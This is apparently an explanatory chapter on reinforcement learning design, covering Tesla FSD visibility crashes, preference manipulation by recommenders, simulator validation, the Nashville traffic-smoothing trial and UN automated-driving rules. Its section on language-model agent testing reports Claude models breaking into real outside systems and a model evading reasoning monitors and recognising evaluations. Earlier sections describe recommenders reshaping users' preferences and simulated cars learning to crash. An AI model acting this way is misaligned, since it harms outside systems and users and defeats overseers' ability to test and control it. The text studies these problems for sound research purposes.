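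Low sun can wash out a camera image so badly that an empty road looks much the same as one with a stopped car. Radar doesn't depend on visible light, so it could tell them apart. In October 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD), which a human driver has to supervise, performs in reduced visibility. An NHTSA summary lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Just Auto reports that in several of them the software lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

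NHTSA moved its investigation of Tesla FSD collisions in reduced visibility to a more detailed stage on March 18, 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). This stage typically comes before a recall, and the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

Part of the investigation concerns a system in Tesla's software that should detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. A car can still hand over control safely when its cameras' view is poor, provided that the software detects how poor it is. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks about the system's possible failure to detect the problem and warn the driver early enough for them to respond.

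The nine crashes are not enough evidence to tell whether cameras are sufficient. Calculating a crash rate would require knowing how far the cars drove in poor visibility, and radar might not have prevented the crashes. A fair test would compare the same cars with and without radar in the same conditions. Tesla may already have relevant evidence. NHTSA has requested the records behind an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage.

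### Distance, gaze and gesture

Designers also decide which signals the software extracts from its sensors. At a four-way stop, people work out who goes first from eye contact, hand gestures and horns as well as position. A car that uses distance alone can't distinguish a pedestrian waving it through from one about to step out if both are three metres away.

One engineering reason to remove such signals is that each one multiplies the number of possible situations. If the software sorts each road user's distance into ten bands, four road users produce 10⁴, or 10,000, combinations. If it also records whether each person is looking at the car, which of three gestures they are making and whether they are sounding a horn, each person can be in 120 conditions, and four people produce about 207 million combinations. A neural network doesn't have to be trained on every combination, but it needs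 examples of the important ones, and some are rare. Fewer signals also mean less computation and fewer parts that can fail.

Cars that measure only distance work badly in places where people negotiate by gesture, which creates the pressure Gilbert and colleagues warn of to redesign streets around such cars. A fleet's operator can improve the software, but it may find it cheaper to have the streets or people's behaviour changed. The white paper quotes Andrew Ng, then on the board of the self-driving company Drive.ai, who wanted companies to "partner with the government to ask people to be lawful and considerate". Regulators, manufacturers and city departments could then end up supporting one company's choice of sensors, and road users whom the software interprets poorly could lose access to the street. Gilbert and colleagues describe this as privatising the roads.

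Their historical precedent is jaywalking. As cars spread, people came to see pedestrians as obstacles, and pedestrians largely gave up control of the streets. This shows that streets and habits can change to suit a vehicle, but the claim about pruned inputs is still a prediction. It is most plausible when one company dominates a city, because several operators with different sensors would find it harder to agree on what to ask for. Some adaptations, such as clearer markings and better-lit crossings, also help human drivers, so the main concern is who decides on the changes and who pays for them.

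### Leaving information out for privacy or fairness

A car that reads people's gazes has to film their faces, including those of people who never agreed to it. Designers may prefer to leave gaze data out even if it would make the car safer. They may also leave out attributes such as race, sex or age so that the policy can't treat people differently because of them.

A company protects users' privacy better by never collecting information, such as their ages, than by collecting it and withholding it from the policy, because it cannot leak records it does not have. Neither approach is enough to ensure fairness, because other inputs can carry the same information.

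Suppose a fifth of a video app's viewers are under 18, and the designers remove age from the observation. If 70% of minors and 10% of adults open the app between three and five in the afternoon, the odds that a viewer at that time is a minor are 0.25 × 7, or 1.75 to 1, which is a probability of 64%. Suppose also that 60% of minors and 10% of adults have watched clips about school exams, and that the two habits are independent within each age group. For a viewer with both habits, the odds rise to 1.75 × 6, or 10.5 to 1, a probability of 91%. If minors find it especially hard to stop watching a certain kind of clip, training will teach the policy to show that kind to viewers with these habits, even if it never estimates anyone's age.

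A reinforcement learning system can also infer a missing attribute from how users respond to its actions, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender did with users' politics. Strongly left-wing users initially click on 40% of left-wing posts, and strongly right-wing users click on 10%. Each click on a left-wing post therefore multiplies the odds that the user is left-wing rather than right-wing by 4, and each ignored left-wing post multiplies them by two thirds. If the odds start even and the user clicks on two of three left-wing posts, the odds rise to 10.7 to 1.

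Leaving out information also limits what the policy can do. If the system doesn't observe age, it can't distinguish a 12-year-old from a 40-year-old with the same viewing history, so the designers can't have the policy suggest a break to the child sooner.

Auditors may need information that the policy must not use. Suppose 10% of the app's sessions last more than two hours. The rate could be 10% in both age groups, or 30% among minors and 5% among adults, and an auditor can't tell which without knowing the ages of at least some viewers. With a random sample of 400 sessions by minors, an auditor could estimate a rate of 30% to within about 4.5 percentage points. The company could ask volunteers for their ages, although volunteers may differ from other viewers, or an outside body could hold the data and keep it out of training. Either way, viewers give up some privacy so that auditors can detect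 unfairness.

The auditor also needs a definition of fairness. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) treat the choice among definitions as a value judgement and point out that some cannot be satisfied together. Such a conflict arises in the pedestrian example if a city wants the car to wait equally often at every site and also to expose people at every site to the same risk. If the car never waits, people at the school face five times the risk of people elsewhere. To bring their risk down to the 1% faced elsewhere, the car has to wait at the school on four passes out of five, which breaks the first requirement. It can meet both requirements only by waiting on every pass at every site.

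### When people's preferences are part of the state

A user's preferences belong to the state of a recommendation problem because they affect what she clicks on next. The system can't observe them directly, but it can change them. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender changes a user's preferences to earn more reward later.

By their definition, a trained policy exploits tampering if, in any state, it makes a different recommendation from the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. Nobody can run this comparison on real users, but engineers can switch the effect off in a simulator.

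Polarising people added little to the simulated recommender's reward. A crude rule that recommended posts at random for the first third of the session, then stayed with the source that had the best click rate, earned a similar total. Yet repeated training runs kept producing the polarising policy. Training can therefore miss an acceptable policy even when one exists with nearly the same reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans reject the apparent remedy of hiding the user's behaviour from the system, because a recommender with no record of past responses can't learn which recommendations work. Another remedy is to estimate the user's preferences once and reward the system for recommending what that fixed estimate predicts she will like. The system then gains nothing from changing what she clicks on. But if she becomes interested in politics for her own reasons, it will keep recommending items that suit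 her old tastes.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting the changes before deployment and penalising them. They represent a user's preferences at step $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and the item she chooses as another list $x_t$. The product $u_t^\top x_t$ measures how engaging she finds it. Their recommender maximises the total over a session of

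$$u_t^\top x_t + u_0^\top x_t + (u_t^{\text{rnd}})^\top x_t$$

The first term measures how well the item fits her current preferences, and the second how well it fits her initial preferences, $u_0$. The third uses $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$, the preferences she would have developed under random recommendations, as a proxy for how her tastes would change without the recommender. A recommender that reshapes her tastes can raise the first term but tends to score lower on the other two.

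In a simulation, Carroll and colleagues compared short-sighted recommenders, which maximise only the next step, with far-sighted ones, which maximise the total over the session. These are the average session totals:

| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
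| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender scores best on users' current preferences and worst on the other two measures. It had moved people towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. As expected, the penalised version does well on the measures it was designed to raise. Its engagement is 30% lower, at 5.28 compared with 7.49. Carroll and colleagues call this slightly lower, but it is a large loss for a business that depends on engagement.

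These scores rely on the users' true preferences, which a real company can't see, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer preferences from records of what the simulated users saw and chose. A penalised recommender trained only against this model scored a total of 15.52 on the three true measures, close to the 16.05 of the version in the table. The model was less reliable for detecting problems, as it gave the unpenalised far-sighted recommender 2.05 on the last measure, where the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the recommenders in the right order.

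All the users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues chose conditions in which manipulation would increase the system's reward. Their baseline, a random feed, is also debatable because it influences people too.

### Which preferences should count

Penalising changes in preferences assumes that earlier or undisturbed preferences should carry some weight. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They describe someone who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant cannot respect both her earlier wish and her present one.

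To study such cases, they replace the single reward function with a family of them, $R_\theta$, one for each state of mind $\theta$ the person might be in. The system's actions can change $\theta$. In their main example, a recommender can show conspiracy theory videos to Bob. In his original state of mind, Bob rates the first video at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further video at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment, showing him the videos earns a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. If showing him nothing earns 0, the system's best policy with a horizon of three steps or more is to convert him.

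Adding $\theta$ to the state would let the system predict Bob's conversion more accurately. It would not determine whether the original Bob or the converted Bob should judge the result. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a weakness in each:

| Whose preferences judge the outcome | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
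| The person at the end | Rewards almost any influence that the person comes to approve of |
| The person at the start | Can lock in views that the person would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often permits only doing nothing |
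| The person now, with no regard to later steps | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| One version of the person whom the designers select | Someone has to make and defend the selection |
| Every version of the person, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |

Judging a system by a person's initial preferences can still give it an incentive to influence that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then rates every step at −10.

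The last answer in the table is their own proposal. A policy $\pi$ passes if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged in state of mind $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must use one that nobody could improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This permits influence that every version welcomes. In Bob's case his two versions disagree about every video, so the system may show him none.

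Kasirzadeh and Evans treat a recommender's influence on preferences as a hazard and urge companies to be very cautious about deploying such systems. The 2024 paper complicates this because influence is sometimes a system's purpose. For example, people may use a therapy chatbot because they want to think differently. Carroll and colleagues show that changing the story in Bob's example can make the influence seem desirable while the mathematics stays the same, so one can't tell from the equations alone whether an influence is legitimate. The equations also leave out people's wishes about the influence itself, such as a wish to come to love opera but not through deception.

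The examples are tiny, and they prove only that each rule can fail, not how often it would in practice. Still, they leave designers with no neutral option. A recommender that maximises clicks already gives authority to whatever its users want when they click, whether or not anyone chose that rule. Carroll and colleagues compare ignoring the problem to seeking fairness by deleting a protected attribute. In both cases, the effect continues but the designers can no longer see it.

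### What better observation leaves open

If the car's designers give it a reliable signal for the school, the policy can wait there, but training may not have taught it to use the signal. Auditors can check by presenting the policy with pairs of inputs that differ only in that signal, a test described later under policy audits.

Even a policy that uses the signal perfectly will drive on at the other nine sites, because the expected cost of driving on is 0.5 and the cost of waiting is 1. Over 1,000 passes at each site, people will step out in front of the car about 90 times in total. Driving on saves passengers time by putting pedestrians at risk. The car would wait at those sites too if the designers had set the cost of someone stepping out above 100 instead of at 50, and they can't work out which figure is right by adding sensors.

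## Building a simulator and showing that its results can be trusted

Engineers can't send children into the road to find out whether a self-driving car waits for them, so they test its policy in a simulator first. After each action, the simulator computes the next state and the observation that the policy receives. The test is informative only if the simulated car, road and people respond enough like the real ones. How closely they must match depends on what the engineers want to learn.

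### From intended use to stated limits

Building a simulator starts with stating what it is for. Ranking two policies takes less accuracy than predicting how much fuel one of them will save, because an error that affects both equally leaves their order unchanged. Carroll and colleagues trained a model of users' preferences that ranked their recommenders correctly but scored one of them far too highly. A company could have used that model to choose a recommender but not to show that the recommender was harmless.

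Engineers then model the dynamics, such as how a car responds to its brakes, and the other actors, such as drivers and pedestrians. They calibrate the model by adjusting its unknown quantities until it reproduces a set of records. To validate it, they compare its predictions with records they did not use for calibration.

Validation needs different data because calibration can hide a missing mechanism. Suppose a car's brakes take 0.2 seconds to act and then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. From a speed of $v$, the stopping distance in metres is

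$$d = 0.2v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 8}$$

which is 29 metres at 20 m/s. Suppose also that the simulator has no brake delay. Its designers can still match the 29 metres exactly by setting the deceleration to 6.9 instead of 8. At 10 m/s, however, the simulated car stops in 7.25 metres and the real one in 8.25, and the extra metre could put it on a crossing. More tests at 20 m/s would never reveal the error, but a few at other speeds would.

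The next step is to measure the simulation gap. If $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ are a policy's average performance in the simulator and in the real environment, the gap is

$$\Delta(\pi) = J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

The gap between simulated and real performance differs from policy to policy, and training tends to find policies that the simulator overrates. Suppose 100 candidate policies would each save 5% of fuel on the road, and the simulator's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best candidate in simulation will appear to save about 10%. Engineers who measured the gap only on an ordinary policy would therefore be too optimistic about the one they selected. They need a limited real trial of the final policy.

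Finally, they list the conditions the validation covered, such as speeds, weather and traffic density. A simulator validated only on dry roads between 10 and 30 m/s provides no evidence about braking on ice, no matter how many icy tests someone runs in it.

### Equations, recordings and learned models

Simulators differ in how they produce the next state, and many combine several methods:

| Type | Source of the next state | Strength | Weakness |
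|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | Equations for motion, heat or fluid flow | Can cover conditions that nobody has recorded | Leaves out whatever the equations omit |
| Log replay | Recorded movements of other actors | Reproduces what real people did | The actors don't react to the policy |
| Learned | A model trained on records of actions and their results | Can capture reactions that are hard to write as equations | Unreliable for actions that are rare in the records |

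Suppose a recorded driver follows 15 metres behind the test car, with both at 20 m/s. In the simulator, the policy brakes at 2 m/s² for four seconds, which the original driver didn't do. The test car falls 16 metres behind its recorded position, and the replayed car drives through it. If the engineers count this as a crash, they blame the policy for a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided. If they ignore it, the policy can learn that braking hard in front of other people carries no penalty.

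A learned simulator can make the driver behind brake, but its prediction may be a guess if the records contain few similar cases. Luo and colleagues' cooling system used disagreement among ten predictive networks to warn of such guesses, and a learned simulator can do the same. The warning can fail because networks trained on the same records may share an error and so agree on a wrong prediction.

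When engineers don't know a quantity exactly, they can vary it during training. This is domain randomisation. The simulator draws a set of conditions $\xi$ from a distribution $p$ at the start of each episode, and training looks for the policy with the best average performance:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big]$$

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) lists mass, drag, engine output, engine inertia and tyre grip as quantities that can vary for a car that smooths traffic. Sensor errors can vary too. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier project in which researchers added a little noise to the sensors of simulated cars at a roundabout. The policy then worked on a real miniature road network without further training.

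Choosing the distribution involves a value judgement. Ignoring the brake delay, a car at 20 m/s stops in 25 metres if it can slow at 8 m/s², and in 50 metres if a slippery road limits it to 4 m/s². A policy that can't observe the grip has to keep the same distance on both roads. If slippery roads make up 1% of the episodes, training may produce a policy that sometimes crashes on them in return for shorter gaps on other roads. If they make up 30%, it probably won't. Randomisation also covers only the quantities that someone thought to vary, so it would not have exposed the missing brake delay.

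### The traffic-smoothing trial near Nashville

In dense traffic, when one driver brakes slightly too hard, the driver behind brakes harder, and a stop-and-go wave travels backwards along the road. The repeated braking and accelerating wastes fuel. A car that leaves a larger gap can absorb the wave by slowing gently while the cars ahead stop and start. In November 2022, Jang and colleagues tested this on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, with a learned policy running on up to 100 Nissan Rogues.

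The team based the simulator on recorded drives because simulating the whole highway would have been slow and hard to calibrate. An instrumented car recorded its speed, its distance from the car ahead and that car's speed on drives along a 14.5-kilometre stretch. In the simulator, a lead car replays one of these drives in a single lane, followed by the policy's car and then 24 simulated human drivers. The lead car cannot react to the cars behind it, but this matters little because a car has little influence on the one in front of it.

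The simulated humans follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how drivers keep their distance:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + \max\left(0,\; vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead, $\Delta v$ the speed at which the gap is closing, and $s^*$ the gap the driver wants. The team set the desired speed $v_0$ to 35 m/s, the following time $T$ to 1.24 seconds, the minimum gap $s_0$ to 2 metres, $a$ to 1.3, $b$ to 2 and $\delta$ to 4. With these values, a driver at 20 m/s who is 40 metres behind a car at the same speed accelerates at 0.58 m/s². If the car ahead slows to 15 m/s, the driver brakes at 1.55 m/s². The team chose settings under which small disturbances grow into waves, and added random noise to trigger the waves.

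The team trained on some of the recorded drives and kept others for evaluation. After an earlier road test with four cars, they had replayed the cars' real movements in the simulator and found a small gap between simulation and reality. This tested how well the simulator modeled the car controlled by the policy more than how well it modeled the drivers behind it.

#### Five versions of the policy

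The first reward penalised only the car's own fuel use and acceleration. In the simulator, cars learned to crash, which ended the penalties. If the penalty is 0.5 per step, for example, driving for 1,000 steps brings a total penalty of 500, while crashing at the tenth step brings a total of 5. The second version added a fixed bonus for each step and a penalty for gaps outside set limits. Cars still crashed, and most of the trained policies made fuel economy worse.

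For the third version, the team counted the fuel of all 25 cars and lengthened the horizon. The crashes stopped, but the policy always kept the largest gap that the software allowed. A small penalty on the gap corrected this in the fourth version. The fifth, which went on the road, used the reward

$$r_t = 1 - c_1 a_t^2 - c_2\,(v_t - v_t^{\text{plan}})^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_t^i - c_4\,\mathbb{1}[\text{gap outside limits}]$$

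where $a_t$ is the car's acceleration, $v_t$ its speed, $v_t^{\text{plan}}$ a target speed from a central server, and $E_t^i$ the fuel use of car $i$. The last term applies only when the gap is too small or too large.

The team deliberately modelled fuel use with smooth curves averaged over many makes of car, rather than with an exact model of one car. In an exact model, fuel use jumps at each gear change, and an optimiser can exploit the jumps by driving at an unsteady speed that suits that car's gearbox. Under the averaged curves, steady driving uses the least fuel.

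The fifth version also had a different action space. Earlier versions set the acceleration directly, which only a few of the available cars would have allowed. The final policy instead set a maximum speed and one of three following times (1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds) for the Rogue's adaptive cruise control, which then controlled the acceleration with its ordinary safety functions.

The team removed the distance to the car ahead from the observation so that the policy would suit more types of car. The policy received the car's speed, current settings and recent accelerations, a signal for whether any car was within about 80 metres ahead, and the server's target speed and recommended maximum gap. At low speeds it also received the car's recent speeds and the targets for points up to a kilometre down the road. The server's traffic data were averaged over stretches of 500 to 800 metres and were about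 three minutes old, long enough for a car at 20 m/s to travel 3.6 kilometres.

The policy combined two policies and switched between them at 60 mph, because the one that worked best in congestion slowed free-flowing traffic by 28% or more. In simulations where it controlled 4% of cars, the combination reduced fuel use per mile by about 3% at a bottleneck and 17–23% in a stop-and-go wave, and made no difference in free-flowing traffic. Its overall effect depends on how often each kind of traffic occurs, so a single percentage can't describe it without those frequencies.

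#### From the simulator to the road

The policy was supposed to run only westbound, in the direction of the morning traffic. The software first determined direction by checking whether the car's latitude was rising, but in stopped traffic, small errors in the satellite position made the latitude appear to fall. The team replaced this test with one that compared the car's position readings against a map and determined the direction by a vote among the last ten readings.

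In response to test drivers' comments, the team also had the software limit each new speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second. At 40 mph, the policy could set any speed from 25 to 45 mph. The cars did not report acceleration directly, so the team estimated it from recent speeds.

More faults appeared during the week of the trial. On Monday, five cars ran the policy while more than 80 used ordinary cruise control, and the server sent only default values. Bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday. More than 80 cars ran the policy on both Wednesday and Thursday. The server went down for about ten minutes on Wednesday, and on Thursday it responded slowly or not at all. On Friday, 100 cars ran the policy and the team recorded no faults.

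The simulator did not model most of these problems. It computed how cars follow one another, but not how a server handles speed requests from a hundred cars. A team that validates only the traffic model should test the rest of the system separately.

#### How certain the fuel savings are

Cameras along 4.2 miles of the highway recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. Jang and colleagues grouped vehicles by their distance behind the nearest car controlled by the policy. Speeds varied less and vehicles burned less fuel per second closer to a controlled car. The spread of speeds and accelerations was measured by the determinant of their covariance matrix. In slower traffic on Friday, the determinant was 10.23 within 300 metres of a controlled car and 14.40 between 300 and 600 metres. The area that the data cover scales with the square root of the determinant, so it was about 16% smaller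 near the controlled cars.

This is some evidence that the policy smoothed traffic, but Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They could not observe the same mornings without the policy, and they considered traffic too variable to compare one day with another. Distance from a controlled car also depends on the lane, the time and the stretch of road, all of which themselves affect speed and fuel use.

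Fuel burned per second is a poor measure of savings when speed also changes, and traffic close behind the controlled cars was slower. Suppose a car far from any controlled car burns 2.0 grams per second at 20 m/s, and one close behind a controlled car burns 1.8 grams per second at 17 m/s. The second car burns 10% less fuel per second but 6% more per kilometre.

The team didn't measure fuel use either, but estimated it from each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) checks such formulas in a laboratory, using cars on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that stands in for the road. Such tests can correct the conversion from speed to fuel, but they can't supply the missing comparison.

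In *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) reconstructed nine weeks of rush-hour trips on the same highway and computed a smoother version of each, with the same travel time and a gap of at most 0.1 miles (160 metres). Passenger cars' carbon dioxide emissions fell by 9.8–14.1%, depending on the lane. This is a useful benchmark, but it would be hard for a real policy to match because the calculation uses the whole trip, including traffic the car has not yet reached.

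In their survey of earlier work, Ji and colleagues list a 12–16% cut for Jang and colleagues' method in the field. Nearly ideal smoothing of every car would save no more than that, so the figure is unlikely to hold for all traffic, although the two teams used different emission models.

A firmer estimate would need many mornings with the policy switched on or off at random. Suppose fuel use per mile varies from morning to morning with a standard deviation of 10%, and the policy saves 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the saving at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 63 mornings with the policy on and 63 with it off. The trial ran the policy on most of the fleet for three mornings. Recording millions of vehicles doesn't remove the need for more mornings, because vehicles on the same morning share the same weather, accidents and traffic.

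### Why simulated people are the weakest part

A car's brakes work the same way whether a person or a policy presses the pedal, but people may behave differently once they notice what the car does. In the simulation of traffic near Nashville, every simulated driver had the same preferred gap and desired speed, and none became impatient.

Other drivers are also more likely to move into gaps large enough to absorb a wave, and impatient drivers behind may tailgate. Ji and colleagues report that both happened in earlier field experiments. Jang and colleagues added a lane-changing model based on recorded data to check that the policy could cope with cars cutting in. But records of ordinary driving contain few examples of how people respond to a car that deliberately leaves a large gap.

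Suppose a controlled car keeps a 60-metre gap to the car ahead, and another driver cuts in, leaving 28 metres. The controlled car can recover the lost 32 metres in 16 seconds by driving 2 m/s slower than the traffic ahead. If this happens every ten minutes, the gap is below 60 metres about 3% of the time. If regular commuters learn to look for these gaps and one of them cuts in every two minutes, the figure rises to 13%, and each recovery slows the drivers behind.

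The commuters' new habit would be domain feedback, and no simulator fitted to earlier records can reproduce it. Validation on a second set of old records won't help, because the habit is missing from both sets. Engineers can make simulated drivers cut in more often until the policy stops working, but this only shows how much change the policy can withstand, not how much will occur. To learn that, they have to release the policy in stages and recalibrate the simulator after each one, as the Chinese data centre did when it handed over its cooling units a few at a time. Even then, a one-month stage won't reveal a habit that takes a year to form.

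### The UN rules on automated driving

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for cars that drive themselves without human supervision. The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a parallel global technical regulation, No. 26. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027.

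Manufacturers have to support their claims with simulation, closed-track tests and trials on real roads. According to UN News, virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal from two weeks before the vote that would require manufacturers to document the scope of every simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. An approval authority can run confirmatory tests. According to a European Commission paper on GlobalAutoRegs, any that it runs virtually should stay within what the toolchain can handle.

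Track tests can expose errors in the simulated car, such as the missing brake delay. They are less useful for checking the simulated pedestrians, because the pedestrians on a test track are usually dummies or staff following a script. Trials on real roads include genuine reactions but few dangerous situations, which is a problem for the failure-search methods described in the next section.

The manufacturer assembles all this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. It also needs a safety management system, a set of company procedures that covers the vehicle from design to retirement and that auditors examine. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach is suitable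 when nobody can list in advance every situation the vehicle may face, but it makes approval depend heavily on how well the authority can find flaws in the manufacturer's argument.

Once the cars are on the road, manufacturers must monitor and report how they perform, and each car must store safety data. These reports can reveal domain feedback that no earlier simulation could include. Crashes are rare, so regulators also want earlier signs of danger. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a study of possible indicators, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance distinguished a random crash from a random stretch of normal driving 88% of the time (a score of 0.883). The records come from human drivers, so the indicator may work less well for cars that make different mistakes.

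The rules already need revision. According to a UK paper dated September 30, 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no provision for assessing them. Japan has proposed reviewing systems in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, because their failures are hard to reproduce and explain.

#### What "unreasonable risk" leaves to judgment

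Under the draft, an automated car must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft sets no single performance figure for meeting this standard. Someone therefore has to decide which human driver to compare the car with, on which roads, and whether a gain for some people can offset a loss for others.

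Suppose that over a certain distance, competent human drivers injure 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians, while an automated system injures 50 people in cars and 30 pedestrians. Total injuries fall by a fifth, but injuries to pedestrians rise by half. Someone who counts all injuries alike could call the risk reasonable, while someone who thinks pedestrians shouldn't bear extra risk for the benefit of passengers could call it unreasonable. They could still disagree even if a perfect simulator had produced these numbers.

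How accurate a simulator must be is also partly a matter of judgment. If it predicts 30 injured pedestrians with an error of up to 10 either way, the true figure could be anywhere from 20, the same as for human drivers, to 40, twice as many. Whether the car goes on sale then depends on the margin that an authority demands. Credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins are still among the open issues in a UN discussion, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, about replacing physical tests with virtual ones in other vehicle rules.

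### Test environments for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts on files, programs and websites, so its simulator is often a set of real computers that engineers have isolated from the outside world. If the isolation fails, the agent's actions can affect systems outside the simulator.

Anthropic reported such failures in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. In four incidents, its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described the test environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the environment was real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

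Telling an agent in its instructions that a test is simulated does not isolate the test. Engineers should block outside connections by default, check the block before the agent starts by trying to reach an outside address from within the environment, and monitor traffic using a machine that the agent can't control. Ghosh's verifier, which has no network access, applies the same principle to calculating rewards.

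If a model can tell that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may not predict its behaviour in use, even if the test reproduces the task perfectly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

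Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of tasks when it doesn't recognise a test and in 1% when it does. If it recognises 80% of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of

$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2.8\%$$

If its successor recognises 95% of the tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 1.45%. Both models break the rule in 10% of real tasks, but the successor looks almost twice as safe in testing.

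Evaluators can look for cues that give a test away by training a classifier to tell records of tests from records of real use. If the classifier succeeds, the model may be able to pick up the same cues, such as invented company names or unusually tidy files. Removing the cues makes the test more realistic, though a capable model may find others that the classifier missed. Evaluators also have to keep the test isolated, since a convincing copy of a company's network is safe only if it has no connection to the real one.

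### The assumptions about people

A credible simulator can show how a policy behaves if the car, the road and the people match its designers' descriptions. The Nashville team learned from its simulator that its first rewards led to crashes and that its best policy for congestion would have slowed an open highway. These findings depend little on the details of human driving, but the predicted fuel savings depend heavily on them, because most of the savings come from the 24 simulated drivers following each controlled car.

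A reviewer can find some of the assumptions about those people among the simulator's settings. The following time of 1.24 seconds and the desired speed of 35 m/s (126 km/h) describe how closely people follow and how fast they want to drive, although these settings look like engineering constants.

Other assumptions don't appear in any of the simulator's settings. The number of cars was fixed, although a smoother highway might attract more of them, which would offset some of the fuel savings. Another assumption was that people would leave the policy switched on. The trial's drivers had volunteered and attended a training session, but an owner who is late for work might turn cruise control off.

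The reward included the fuel used by the drivers behind but not their time. On the real highway, traffic moved more slowly close behind the controlled cars. By leaving time out of the reward, the team settled a value choice about whether those drivers should give up some time so that the road as a whole uses less fuel.

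## Searching for failures in simulation and estimating how often they occur

Suppose a simulator gives a car 100 points for each completed trip and −1,000 for a crash. A cautious policy never crashes and averages 100. A faster policy earns 100.2 on every trip it completes but crashes once in 10,000 trips. It averages 100.09, so it ranks above the cautious policy. Engineers who run 1,000 test trips with the faster policy have a 90% chance of seeing no crash.

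An average score or a short run of successful tests can hide a rare disaster. Engineers need to know how many tests would be enough. If they can't run that many, they have to search for failures deliberately.

### How many trials without a failure are enough

If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, it gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with confidence $C$ that the failure rate is below $p$, engineers need enough trials that a policy failing at rate $p$ would pass them all with a probability of at most $1 - C$:

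$$(1-p)^n \le 1 - C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For 95% confidence, $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, and for small $p$ the denominator is about $-p$, so $n$ is roughly $3/p$. Showing that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

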